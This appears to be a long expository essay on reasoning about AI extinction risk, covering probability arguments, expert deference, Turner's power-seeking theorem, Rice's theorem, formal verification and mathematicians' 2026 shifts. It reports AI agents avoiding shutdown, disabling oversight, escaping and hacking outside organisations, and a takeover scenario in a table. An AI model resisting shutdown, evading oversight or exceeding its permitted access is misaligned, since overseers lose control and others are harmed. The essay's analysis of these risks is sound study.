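Harms also gave an example in which splitting into stages exaggerates the danger. Humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who finds a 99% chance of survival plausible for each year would conclude that the chance of extinction within the century is 63%. Yudkowsky's own side is open to a similar complaint, which appears in the dialogue. Anyone who argues that alignment will fail because researchers must solve dozens of problems on the first attempt is also multiplying a long list of probabilities.

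In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They describe four main ways: powerful AI proves too hard to build, everyone agrees to ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Each faces a difficulty. A ban, for example, would have to hold worldwide even though every country would have a reason to break it. It seems fair that anyone who rejects the risk should have to defend at least one of these stories.

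But disaster still requires all four to fail, so the arithmetic is the same. If each has an even chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. To bring the risk below 1%, each would need a chance of about 68%. People who choose middling probabilities tend to arrive at roughly 5% however they divide up the problem, so agreement between their estimates is weak evidence that 5% is right.

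Whether a chain of multiplied probabilities understates the risk depends on how many other routes to disaster it leaves out. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate much too low. Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for other ways AI could seize power. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* multiplies the probabilities of four steps to get a 5.25% risk from the first project to build general AI, and argues that few scenarios fall outside those steps.

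*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each route to catastrophe and then adds them up will greatly overestimate the total. If ten routes each have a 1% chance and a nervous reader gives each one 4%, the total rises from about 10% to about 40%. Carlsmith's chain is a reasonable guide to the chance that AI seizes power, but it leaves out catastrophes that people cause using AI.

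### When the conclusion seems absurd

A reader can agree that an argument is valid and still consistently reject its conclusion by rejecting one of its premises. Mathematicians routinely reason this way. When they see a short proof that 1 = 2, they know that it contains an illegal step, probably a division by zero, before they find it. This is reasonable because they are far more certain that 1 and 2 are different than that every step is legal.

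There are some grounds for rejecting warnings of extinction from AI, though they are not conclusive. Carlsmith admits that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, recalls growing up with predictions of disaster from overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Most of these disasters did not happen. He concluded that pessimists easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none.

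This record is a good reason for a low prior, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because some warnings were heeded. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering largely because governments banned the chemicals responsible. In physics, seeming absurd is also a poor reason to reject a claim. As a teenager, Nielsen thought it obviously wrong that moving clocks run slow, as relativity predicts, but he changed his mind because he could not otherwise explain many observed facts.

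A reader who rejects a conclusion as absurd should be able to say which premise to give up. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that all the premises are true. The conclusion must then be at least 30% likely, so a reader who puts it at 1% has to lower the estimate for the premises. If no premise seems weaker on a second look, the reader may be rejecting the conclusion because of a feeling that has no evidence behind it.

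Sometimes people disagree about a premise that nobody has stated. Nielsen asks people to forget about AI and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle for a cheap, simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world. Some people cannot believe that such a recipe could exist, while others, including many scientists with broad knowledge of technology, find it plausible. He thinks these intuitions influence what people believe about superintelligence, which might find the recipe if there is one.

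Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* describes such a recipe, for a form of ice that freezes any water it touches at room temperature. A common objection is that if this were possible, it would already have happened by chance somewhere in the oceans. Nielsen replies that this makes an accident unlikely but is little evidence about what somebody could design on purpose. Something slightly similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a way of living on sunlight that filled the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life then on Earth.

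In a later talk, Nielsen argues that people who doubt that an AI would rebel often dismiss the whole risk too quickly. Someone could reject every premise about machines seeking power and still worry that obedient machines will help a murderous cult design a virus.

### Distrusting every clever argument

Some readers have learned from experience not to trust their own sense of what is convincing. Scott Alexander described this in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

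He escaped by reading other eccentric historians. They were also convincing, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He decided that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors. If someone offered him a good argument for a new theory, he would admit it made sense but refuse to change his mind.

By Bayes' rule, readers who find false arguments as convincing as true ones should keep their original belief even when an argument convinces them, because being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of one. Most people can tell true arguments from false ones somewhat better than that. Suppose a reader is convinced by 80% of the sound arguments in a field and 60% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so a reader who initially gave the conclusion a 1% chance should raise that to only 1.3%, however compelling the argument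 felt.

This kind of distrust is most reasonable when readers cannot check the claims, the field is full of persuasive nonsense, and there are reliable experts to follow. Alexander thinks it protects most people from swindlers and fanatics. He also thinks it is why good doctors ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them, since many medical findings turn out to be wrong.

Deferring to experts works less well for AI, because the experts disagree. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award and hold opposite views of the danger. A reader who ignores all the arguments still needs a starting assumption, and "nothing will happen" is only one of several. Mathematicians and computer scientists also have less excuse than most people for deferring on the technical parts, since they can check whether an experiment supports the claims made about it.

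The policy also has a drawback for everyone else. Alexander points out that if nobody took strange arguments seriously, nobody would discover when a basic belief was wrong. He doesn't apply the policy to AI, and he gives extinction a 20% chance. He says he still trusts his reasoning on most subjects. But a reader without his background could reasonably wait before accepting the argument and give more weight to whether predictions come true.

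### Three persuasion paradoxes

Some of the difficulty comes from the subject as well as the reader. Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to give a strong argument for extinction risk from AI, and he thinks they also make it hard to give one against it.

The most convincing way to show that a disaster is possible would be to describe every step, but a workable description would help someone cause it. Nielsen gives the example of a recipe for making an antimatter bomb cheaply. Responsible people leave out such details, and critics then complain that the story is vague. Nielsen sympathises with an investor who made this complaint, but thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

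This is a fair defence, but someone with no details to withhold could use it too, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. One partial solution is to show the details to a few people whom others trust, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project did when they checked in secret whether a bomb could ignite the air. But outsiders still have to rely on testimony.

A warning that is convincing enough also changes what people do. Nielsen writes that if someone had published convincing evidence around 1940 that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. If none had been built, the predicted disaster would never have happened, even though the warning was correct. This makes it hard to judge warnings by their results, since a disaster that people prevented looks much like one that was never possible.

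A warning about what will happen if people do nothing can be persuasive and well supported even if they act and prevent the harm. Cryptographers are replacing existing encryption because they believe quantum computers would otherwise break it, and if no secrets leak afterward, that won't mean they were wrong. Similarly, Nielsen dislikes asking people for their probability of doom because the answer depends on choices people have yet to make.

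No human can fully describe what something much cleverer than any human would do. If people could work out a route to extinction in detail, that route would not require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters more intelligent than themselves. Nielsen notes that some limits are known, because a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

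A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves, because programs have won thousands of games. Believers often answer doubts with this example, but no such record exists for contests between humanity and a machine, and experiments in the real world are slower and less certain than moves on a board.

Nielsen thinks these difficulties explain why people fall back on what he calls "vibe and tribe". Physicists don't divide into camps over whether moving clocks run slow, because measurements settled the question. On AI, he sees people change their minds about details but hardly ever about the main question, unless their friends do. He considers this a sensible response to weak evidence on both sides.

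### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Many people say they will worry about AI when it becomes more capable, or when more experts are alarmed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that if they expect either change, they should already be somewhat worried.

The reason is the same averaging rule that made good cruxes hard to find. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of their possible future estimates. Suppose someone puts a risk at 10% and thinks there is an even chance that next year's evidence will raise their estimate to 18%. Otherwise it must fall to 2%, because the average of 18% and 2% is 10%. If they think it would fall only to 8%, the average is 13%, and their estimate should already be 13%.

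This also limits how far anyone can expect an estimate to rise. A person at 1% can give at most a 10% chance to reaching 10%, because a 10% chance of reaching 10% already accounts for the whole 1%. In general, nobody should give more than a one-in-*x* chance to their estimate growing *x*-fold. Carlsmith applies this to David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should be at least 99.99% sure they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

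A person's estimate of a risk today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. They may still be able to predict which way their estimate will probably move, though people often misunderstand the rule to mean that they can't. In an example Carlsmith wrote before GPT-6 came out, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be alarmingly clever, in which case they would put the probability of doom at 50%. If GPT-6 disappoints, they would put it at 10%. Their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). It will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a smaller chance that it will fall by 32.

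Someone who expects to survive a danger can still expect to become more worried about it first. Katja Grace suggested the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile before where it would be will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%.

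Some sceptics could be in this position about AI. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who shared those views should become more worried as progress speeds up, but only until their estimate reaches about 10%. If it reached 40%, either they would have seen something worse than rapid progress or the 10% would have been too low.

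Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had given a 65% chance that the powerful systems in his argument would be possible by 2070, so his overall risk estimate of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were possible. When he imagined facing them, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

The rule has practical limits because people do not have a complete list of their future estimates, and a new argument can make them realize that an old estimate was careless. In that case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and changing the estimate. He also reports that his worry varies from day to day. Grace suggests that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimate may depend on which part they are considering.

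### Intuition that lags behind belief

A person can accept an argument and still not feel that it is true. Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the danger of AI, at a picnic in 2013. He later came to think the argument was strong, but it still felt unreal. He could picture nuclear war as flames and ash, but he had no picture of a disaster caused by AI, and a colleague he asked for one said "whirling knives".

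Carlsmith at first treated his intuitive doubt as a warning that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because he has repeatedly felt surprised by things he already expected. He had believed for years that language models would improve quickly, but when he used a new one, he still felt that something had changed. In 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. This made it feel more likely to him that he was living in a simulation himself, although a friend had predicted such experiments months earlier and he had agreed.

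People seem to expect intuitively that the future will resemble the present. Carlsmith compares this to young men who enlist at the start of a war. They might say that some of their friends will die, but they only understand it in the trenches. Most people know that they will die one day, yet a terminal diagnosis still shocks them. In such cases, the fact that a belief doesn't feel true is very weak evidence that it is false.

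Intuition deserves more trust when experience has trained it. A mathematician who senses that a proof is wrong has seen many proofs succeed and fail, so that sense may be better evidence than the failure to find an error. Nobody has had similar practice with superintelligence, so the mathematician's intuition about whether it would cause extinction is closer in reliability to an ordinary person's.

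Seeing something up close can also mislead. Someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once the plane takes off, but expecting that fear is no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self on AI, who will have more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. He says he should also trust that future self if the machines turn out to be less frightening than he expected.

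Bringing feelings into line with beliefs can also be painful. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* describes how this hurt a writer who came to feel, as well as believe, that death was certain and that AI might cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that making the danger vivid isn't good for everyone.

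## What has formal mathematics added to the argument about AI risk?

Most premises in the case for extinction risk from AI are judgements on which careful people disagree. A proof could end some of that disagreement if someone stated a premise precisely enough to prove it. Instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means serve very different goals, is the premise that has attracted the most mathematical work.

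### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers expect intelligent machines to seek power, while others reply that this expectation only projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Some of the formal work on AI risk uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each other situation. A reward function gives every situation a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward in the long run.

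Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or continue, in which case it chooses one of three situations and stays there for good. The reward for each of these four endings is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and continuing is best with probability 3/4. If continuing led to 99 endings instead of three, it would be best 99% of the time. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent has a survival instinct or dislikes being shut down.

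The theorem counts reward assignments instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest in only 6 of them. In the proof, whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes continuing the better choice. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so the assignments that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour continuing.

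The general theorem covers any choice in which the long-run possibilities after one action contain a copy of the possibilities after the other, provided the two sets are suitably separate. "Most reward functions" here means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues left open whether the tendency must get stronger, as it does in the small case, when there are many ways to match the smaller set to parts of the larger one.

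One formal definition of an agent's power in a situation is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue and choose among outcomes A, B and C. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the best of A, B and C averages 0.75, while shutdown averages 0.5, so continuing gives the agent more power.

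It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one counterexample, an agent can go quickly to either of two endings, or take a slower route that also keeps a third ending open. The slower route gives the agent more power, but it is worth taking only if the third ending is the best, which happens a third of the time.

Turner and colleagues also applied the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. In the position they chose, a ghost kills the player if the player goes left, while other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions make staying alive optimal, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

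### From optimal agents to real ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They use a lottery to show why this matters. Some policy would pick the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They suggest measuring a limited agent's power by what it knows how to do. By that measure, an agent may gain more power by going where it knows a few good options than by going where there are many it could never find. They still expect their main conclusions to extend to imperfect agents, partly because researchers keep trying to make trained systems closer to optimal.

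The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, including absurd ones, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. In the small case, a developer who wanted the agent to accept shutdown could give shutdown the highest reward. Turner and colleagues reply that in a complicated world it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that they haven't proved.

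David Thorstad's objection that a system can find power useful without pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity also applies to the theorem by Turner and colleagues. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps its options open, which counts as seeking power in their sense, but it hasn't taken anything from anyone. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in this sense would take it from others.

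Turner has since objected to people citing the theorem as evidence that trained systems will seek power. In 2022 he argued that many researchers, himself included, had misunderstood what reward does. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. The trained network need not have reward, or any reward function, as its goal, so a theorem about agents that maximise a reward function may not describe it.

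The theorem counters part of Yann LeCun's argument that machines won't want to dominate unless someone builds in that desire. It shows that an agent could have reason to avoid shutdown without wanting to dominate. Whether trained systems behave this way has to be tested in experiments, such as those in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism.

### Rice's theorem and the claim that safety is impossible to check

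Turner's theorem makes the danger look more natural. Other mathematical arguments are meant to show that nobody could ever verify that an AI is safe. They rest on a result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which depends on Alan Turing's 1936 work.

Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D reads its own text, it must stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

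Rice extended this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". To find out whether a program P stops, one could give the checker a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. A similar argument works for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't.

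In 2021 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and several colleagues applied computability theory to superintelligence. They imagined software that would simulate an AI and halt it if it was about to harm people, and they showed that no such software could work for every possible AI program. Roman Yampolskiy has used similar results to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI.

Rice's theorem is correct, but people often draw too strong a conclusion from it. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A developer needs an answer about only one program, and can choose which program to build. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program never prints "attack", and for a program that only adds two numbers the proof is easy. A checker can also be useful if it approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest,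 including some harmless ones.

Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so if its input and output are limited in length, someone could in principle check every case. There are far too many cases to do this in practice, but better methods can reduce that problem, whereas no method can overcome a limit proved by a theorem. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs for months is closer to the general case that the theorem covers, which gives developers a reason to restrict what it can run.

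Finally, the theorem applies just as well to word processors and aircraft software, so it can't show that AI is especially dangerous.

### What 123 proofs covered

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever crash. In October 2026 Anthropic and a verification company called Theorem nevertheless answered a version of this question for many widely used programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

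Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. This method, called fuzzing, can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. An eight-byte input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

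Claude turned the existing tests into precise statements. It set out to prove that a program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, rather than checking only the inputs someone had tried. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No person had to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checked every step.

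Proofs failed where programs had real faults, and Claude found hundreds of faults that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Another affected libexpat, a popular library for reading structured text files. Claude repaired faults and then proved the corrected versions safe. An AI developer who can't prove that a system is safe could also repair it and try the proof again, but repairing a network is much harder when nobody understands how it works.

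The guarantee covers only what the specification describes. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They mostly show that a program won't crash, so a decompression program that always returned an empty file could satisfy such a specification. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib, Claude also proved that the program follows the published standard for its data format. That was possible because engineers had already written down what the software should do.

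In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software engineer Alperen Keles (2026) points out that people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof. Keles wants people to name the properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic and Theorem worked with the compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The old dispute about whether anyone can prove that a program works was largely about the assumptions that remain, and AI has made the proofs easier to produce without removing those assumptions.

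Someone also has to choose what to prove. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. This is a minor problem for a compression library and a much bigger one for an AI system that deals with people. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that could be used in a proof about such a system.

Proofs about AI systems are already possible when the property is simple enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves which language model wrote a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to check that a company is serving the model the evaluator tested. The proof does not show whether the reply is honest or the model is safe. Producing it takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running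 the model. The developers warn that their paper, their formal statement of the method and the running code may not match exactly.

One ambitious proposal, from Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), is to supply the missing specification with scientific models of real systems and prove mathematically that an AI would behave as intended within them. ARIA, a British government research agency, made this one of its original funding areas and absorbed it into a broader one in August 2026. The approach seems most promising where good models exist, as they do for an electricity grid. Nobody has a good model of politics, which would limit the value of any proof about how an AI would affect it.

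### Sorting the ways humanity could die

Mathematicians can also clarify an argument by classifying cases. Critch and Tsimerman sorted the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. They wrote a story for each of the five cases.

| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, and it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food |
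| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a harsher attack, until the war is global |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its own staff |
| Individuals | A group that wants humanity dead rehearses its plan in detailed simulations until it works |
| AI itself | A social media system acquires a more capable AI, takes over the internet and many robots, and people end up as raw material |

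The list is complete by construction, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did, and any intention must belong to a state, an institution, an individual or a machine. Critch and Tsimerman assign a scenario that fits several categories to the earliest one. Humanity therefore has to avoid all five to survive, which they call a tautology.

Completeness is not evidence that any of the five categories is likely, or even possible. One could sort all alien invasions into deliberate and accidental ones, but that would give nobody more reason to expect one. Each story is much less probable than the category it illustrates, because all of its many details would have to come true. Finding a flaw in the story about drones refutes only one route to a war between states.

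The classification is most useful for showing which risks an objection addresses. The argument that machines have no wish to dominate addresses only the last row of the table. Someone fully convinced by it still needs a reason to dismiss the other four rows, in which people do the killing or the deaths are unintended.

The category with no intention to kill is probably the most neglected in debates about hostile machines. In its scenario, humans become a small minority of both consumers and voters, and the economy stops producing food for them. Critch and Tsimerman's list covers every way of killing humanity, but it leaves out gradual extinction through falling birth rates.

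### Turning the problem into mathematics

Critch and Tsimerman have since tried to attract other theorists. In September 2026, shortly after Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, they founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the nonprofit plans to hire dozens of people from mathematics, computer science and physics, and it received its first $10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It will work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

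*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute wants to develop reusable methods for quantifying the risks of AI. If it succeeded, people could argue about how a risk estimate was calculated instead of comparing hunches. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says one central question is how to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute's first research semester begins in January 2027. It will sometimes publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review, because Tsimerman sees the work as a race.

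In an October 2024 talk, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2024), the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine used a problem from his own field, about particles that wander at random and fall asleep, to show what language models could and couldn't do. He then wrote a survey inviting mathematicians to work on safety. While he was writing it, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research programmes. Levine has put the problems online for anyone to work on and calls the collection a work in progress. Its value depends on whether the problems matter for safety, which is harder to judge than whether a proposed solution is correct.

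Other mathematicians have organised similar efforts. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* describes a nearly six-week programme in late 2025, and Liokumovich lectured on the subject at the Fields Institute in Toronto (*Mathematics for AI Safety*, 2026).

Some mathematicians who have looked at the problems doubt that the problems are ready for this. One contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion, complained that many are "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agreed. The contributor said that many of the problems that are too hard ask for proofs about programs in general, which are so varied that little is true of all of them. Rice's theorem is an extreme example of this difficulty. Researchers make progress by studying only programs with more structure, as Anthropic and Theorem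 did with their libraries.

The ill-defined problems include how an agent should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. It is easy to imagine a coin landing the other way, but it isn't clear what it would mean for 7 to be even, because that contradicts the rest of arithmetic. An agent that doesn't yet know the answer to a calculation might still need to work out what it should do for each possible answer. Before anyone can prove a theorem about this kind of reasoning, someone has to decide what properties it should have, which is partly a philosophical question. The contributor thought progress was possible, but warned that a version of the problem precise enough to solve might no longer have much to do with AI.

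Turner's theorem shows that it is reasonable to be wary of formalizing vague ideas. Its proofs use an exact definition of the vague word "power", but Turner later doubted that the theorem described trained systems. But vague ideas have also become good mathematics. Before 1936 nobody had a satisfactory definition of a mechanical procedure, and Turing's definition made his own theorem and Rice's possible.

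Tsimerman is optimistic for a related reason. He says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on questions whose answers they don't know. But mathematicians usually work on questions that somebody has already stated precisely. The Riemann hypothesis was open for more than 160 years, and everyone agreed all along on what would count as a proof.

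A more basic objection in the discussion was that mathematics has so far mostly helped companies make AI more capable and has done little to make it controllable. If that continues, recruiting mathematicians could do harm, since people who learn how neural networks work can use the knowledge for either purpose. Another participant, who works on alignment theory, thought that even three times all the research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem. He would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence.

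## What changed some mathematicians' minds in 2026?

Mathematicians had little professional reason to think about extinction risk from AI while AI was bad at mathematics. That changed over a few months in 2026, when AI systems settled problems that some mathematicians had spent years on. Some mathematicians decided that warnings about extinction deserved serious attention, while many others worried mainly about their profession.

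### A year of results

In 2023 the leading AI models struggled with arithmetic, and by 2025 they nearly matched the world's best high-school competitors, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, known as the unit distance conjecture, by finding an arrangement with more such pairs than the limit allows.

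In July, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians opened in Philadelphia, Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. The counterexample fitted in a tweet, so mathematicians could check it themselves (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it released more than 700 papers covering hundreds of other problems (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November (Defector, *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced it with Claude.

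Even people who followed AI closely misjudged how fast it would progress. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, suggested in October that nobody should expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, mocked predictions that AI would do everything better than people, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The bet made his scepticism easier to test because it set out in advance what would count against him. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. He changed his mind about AI's ability, but losing the bet did not commit him to any view about extinction.

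### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman, the Toronto mathematician who helped classify the ways AI might kill everyone, knew that AI systems would improve, but for a long time he didn't believe they would become as powerful as they have. Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026) dates his change of mind to 2022, when he tried ChatGPT. He saw no reason why a program that could talk about chocolate and write poems couldn't also talk about mathematics and write equations.

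The inference was bolder than it sounds, because the ChatGPT of 2022 often got simple sums wrong. Tsimerman expected such errors to disappear, and they largely did. He still reasons this way. When Understanding AI's reporter mentioned the common view that AI will never be good at building new theories, Tsimerman replied that people had first said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research. This argument from failed predictions has held up well so far, but it only supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of how AI will use those abilities.

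Tsimerman was worried about extinction before the results of 2026. He and Andrew Critch published their classification in the summer of 2025, when AI had not yet solved a famous open problem. The 2026 results changed his plans. He had tried the unit distance problem himself and failed. By July he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

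On 23 July Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. When the four winners were asked what they would do next, one planned to carry on with differential equations, another had no idea, and Tsimerman said he was starting a job on safety at OpenAI (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*). He told Understanding AI the next day that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety.

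Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that, besides the proofs, Tsimerman pointed to safety incidents, including an OpenAI agent with hacking abilities that had got loose the day before the congress. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks that internal agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so. These incidents are much better evidence of danger than the proofs, because they show what some systems did without being told to.

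Tsimerman describes current safety practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it has been good for long enough. He would prefer controlled tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some other condition is met, though he admits that this is far easier to say than to do. Computer scientists also wanted guarantees when they argued for proving programs correct instead of only testing them. Tsimerman also wants governments and international bodies to examine every model before its release, using tests that they keep updating and debate in public.

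Tsimerman's move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*, and the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. Leaving at the top of his profession may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, and so weaker evidence about the risk, because Tsimerman expected mathematics to lose much of what he enjoyed about it. He told Quanta Magazine that in the middle of a problem "you just want to win", and he thought that machines were about to win. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) adds that AI companies can offer salaries that are hard to imagine, though it doubts that money mainly drives mathematicians.

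On the other hand, he had interned at a trading firm as a student and could have found lucrative, competitive work unrelated to extinction. In September he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. His choices are fairly good evidence that he is sincere, but other people still have to judge his reasons.

### Timothy Gowers

Timothy Gowers, whose argument about the digits of π appeared in the experiments on authority, was at first much less worried. In November 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly asked for a long recorded conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on why credible people fear extinction from AI. Somebody suggested Gowers, and the two talked for three hours in January 2025. The recording never appeared. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that this was probably because he had little to offer beyond elementary objections,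 although there were also problems with the sound. His main argument in the conversation was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and that it was far from clear that AI had any.

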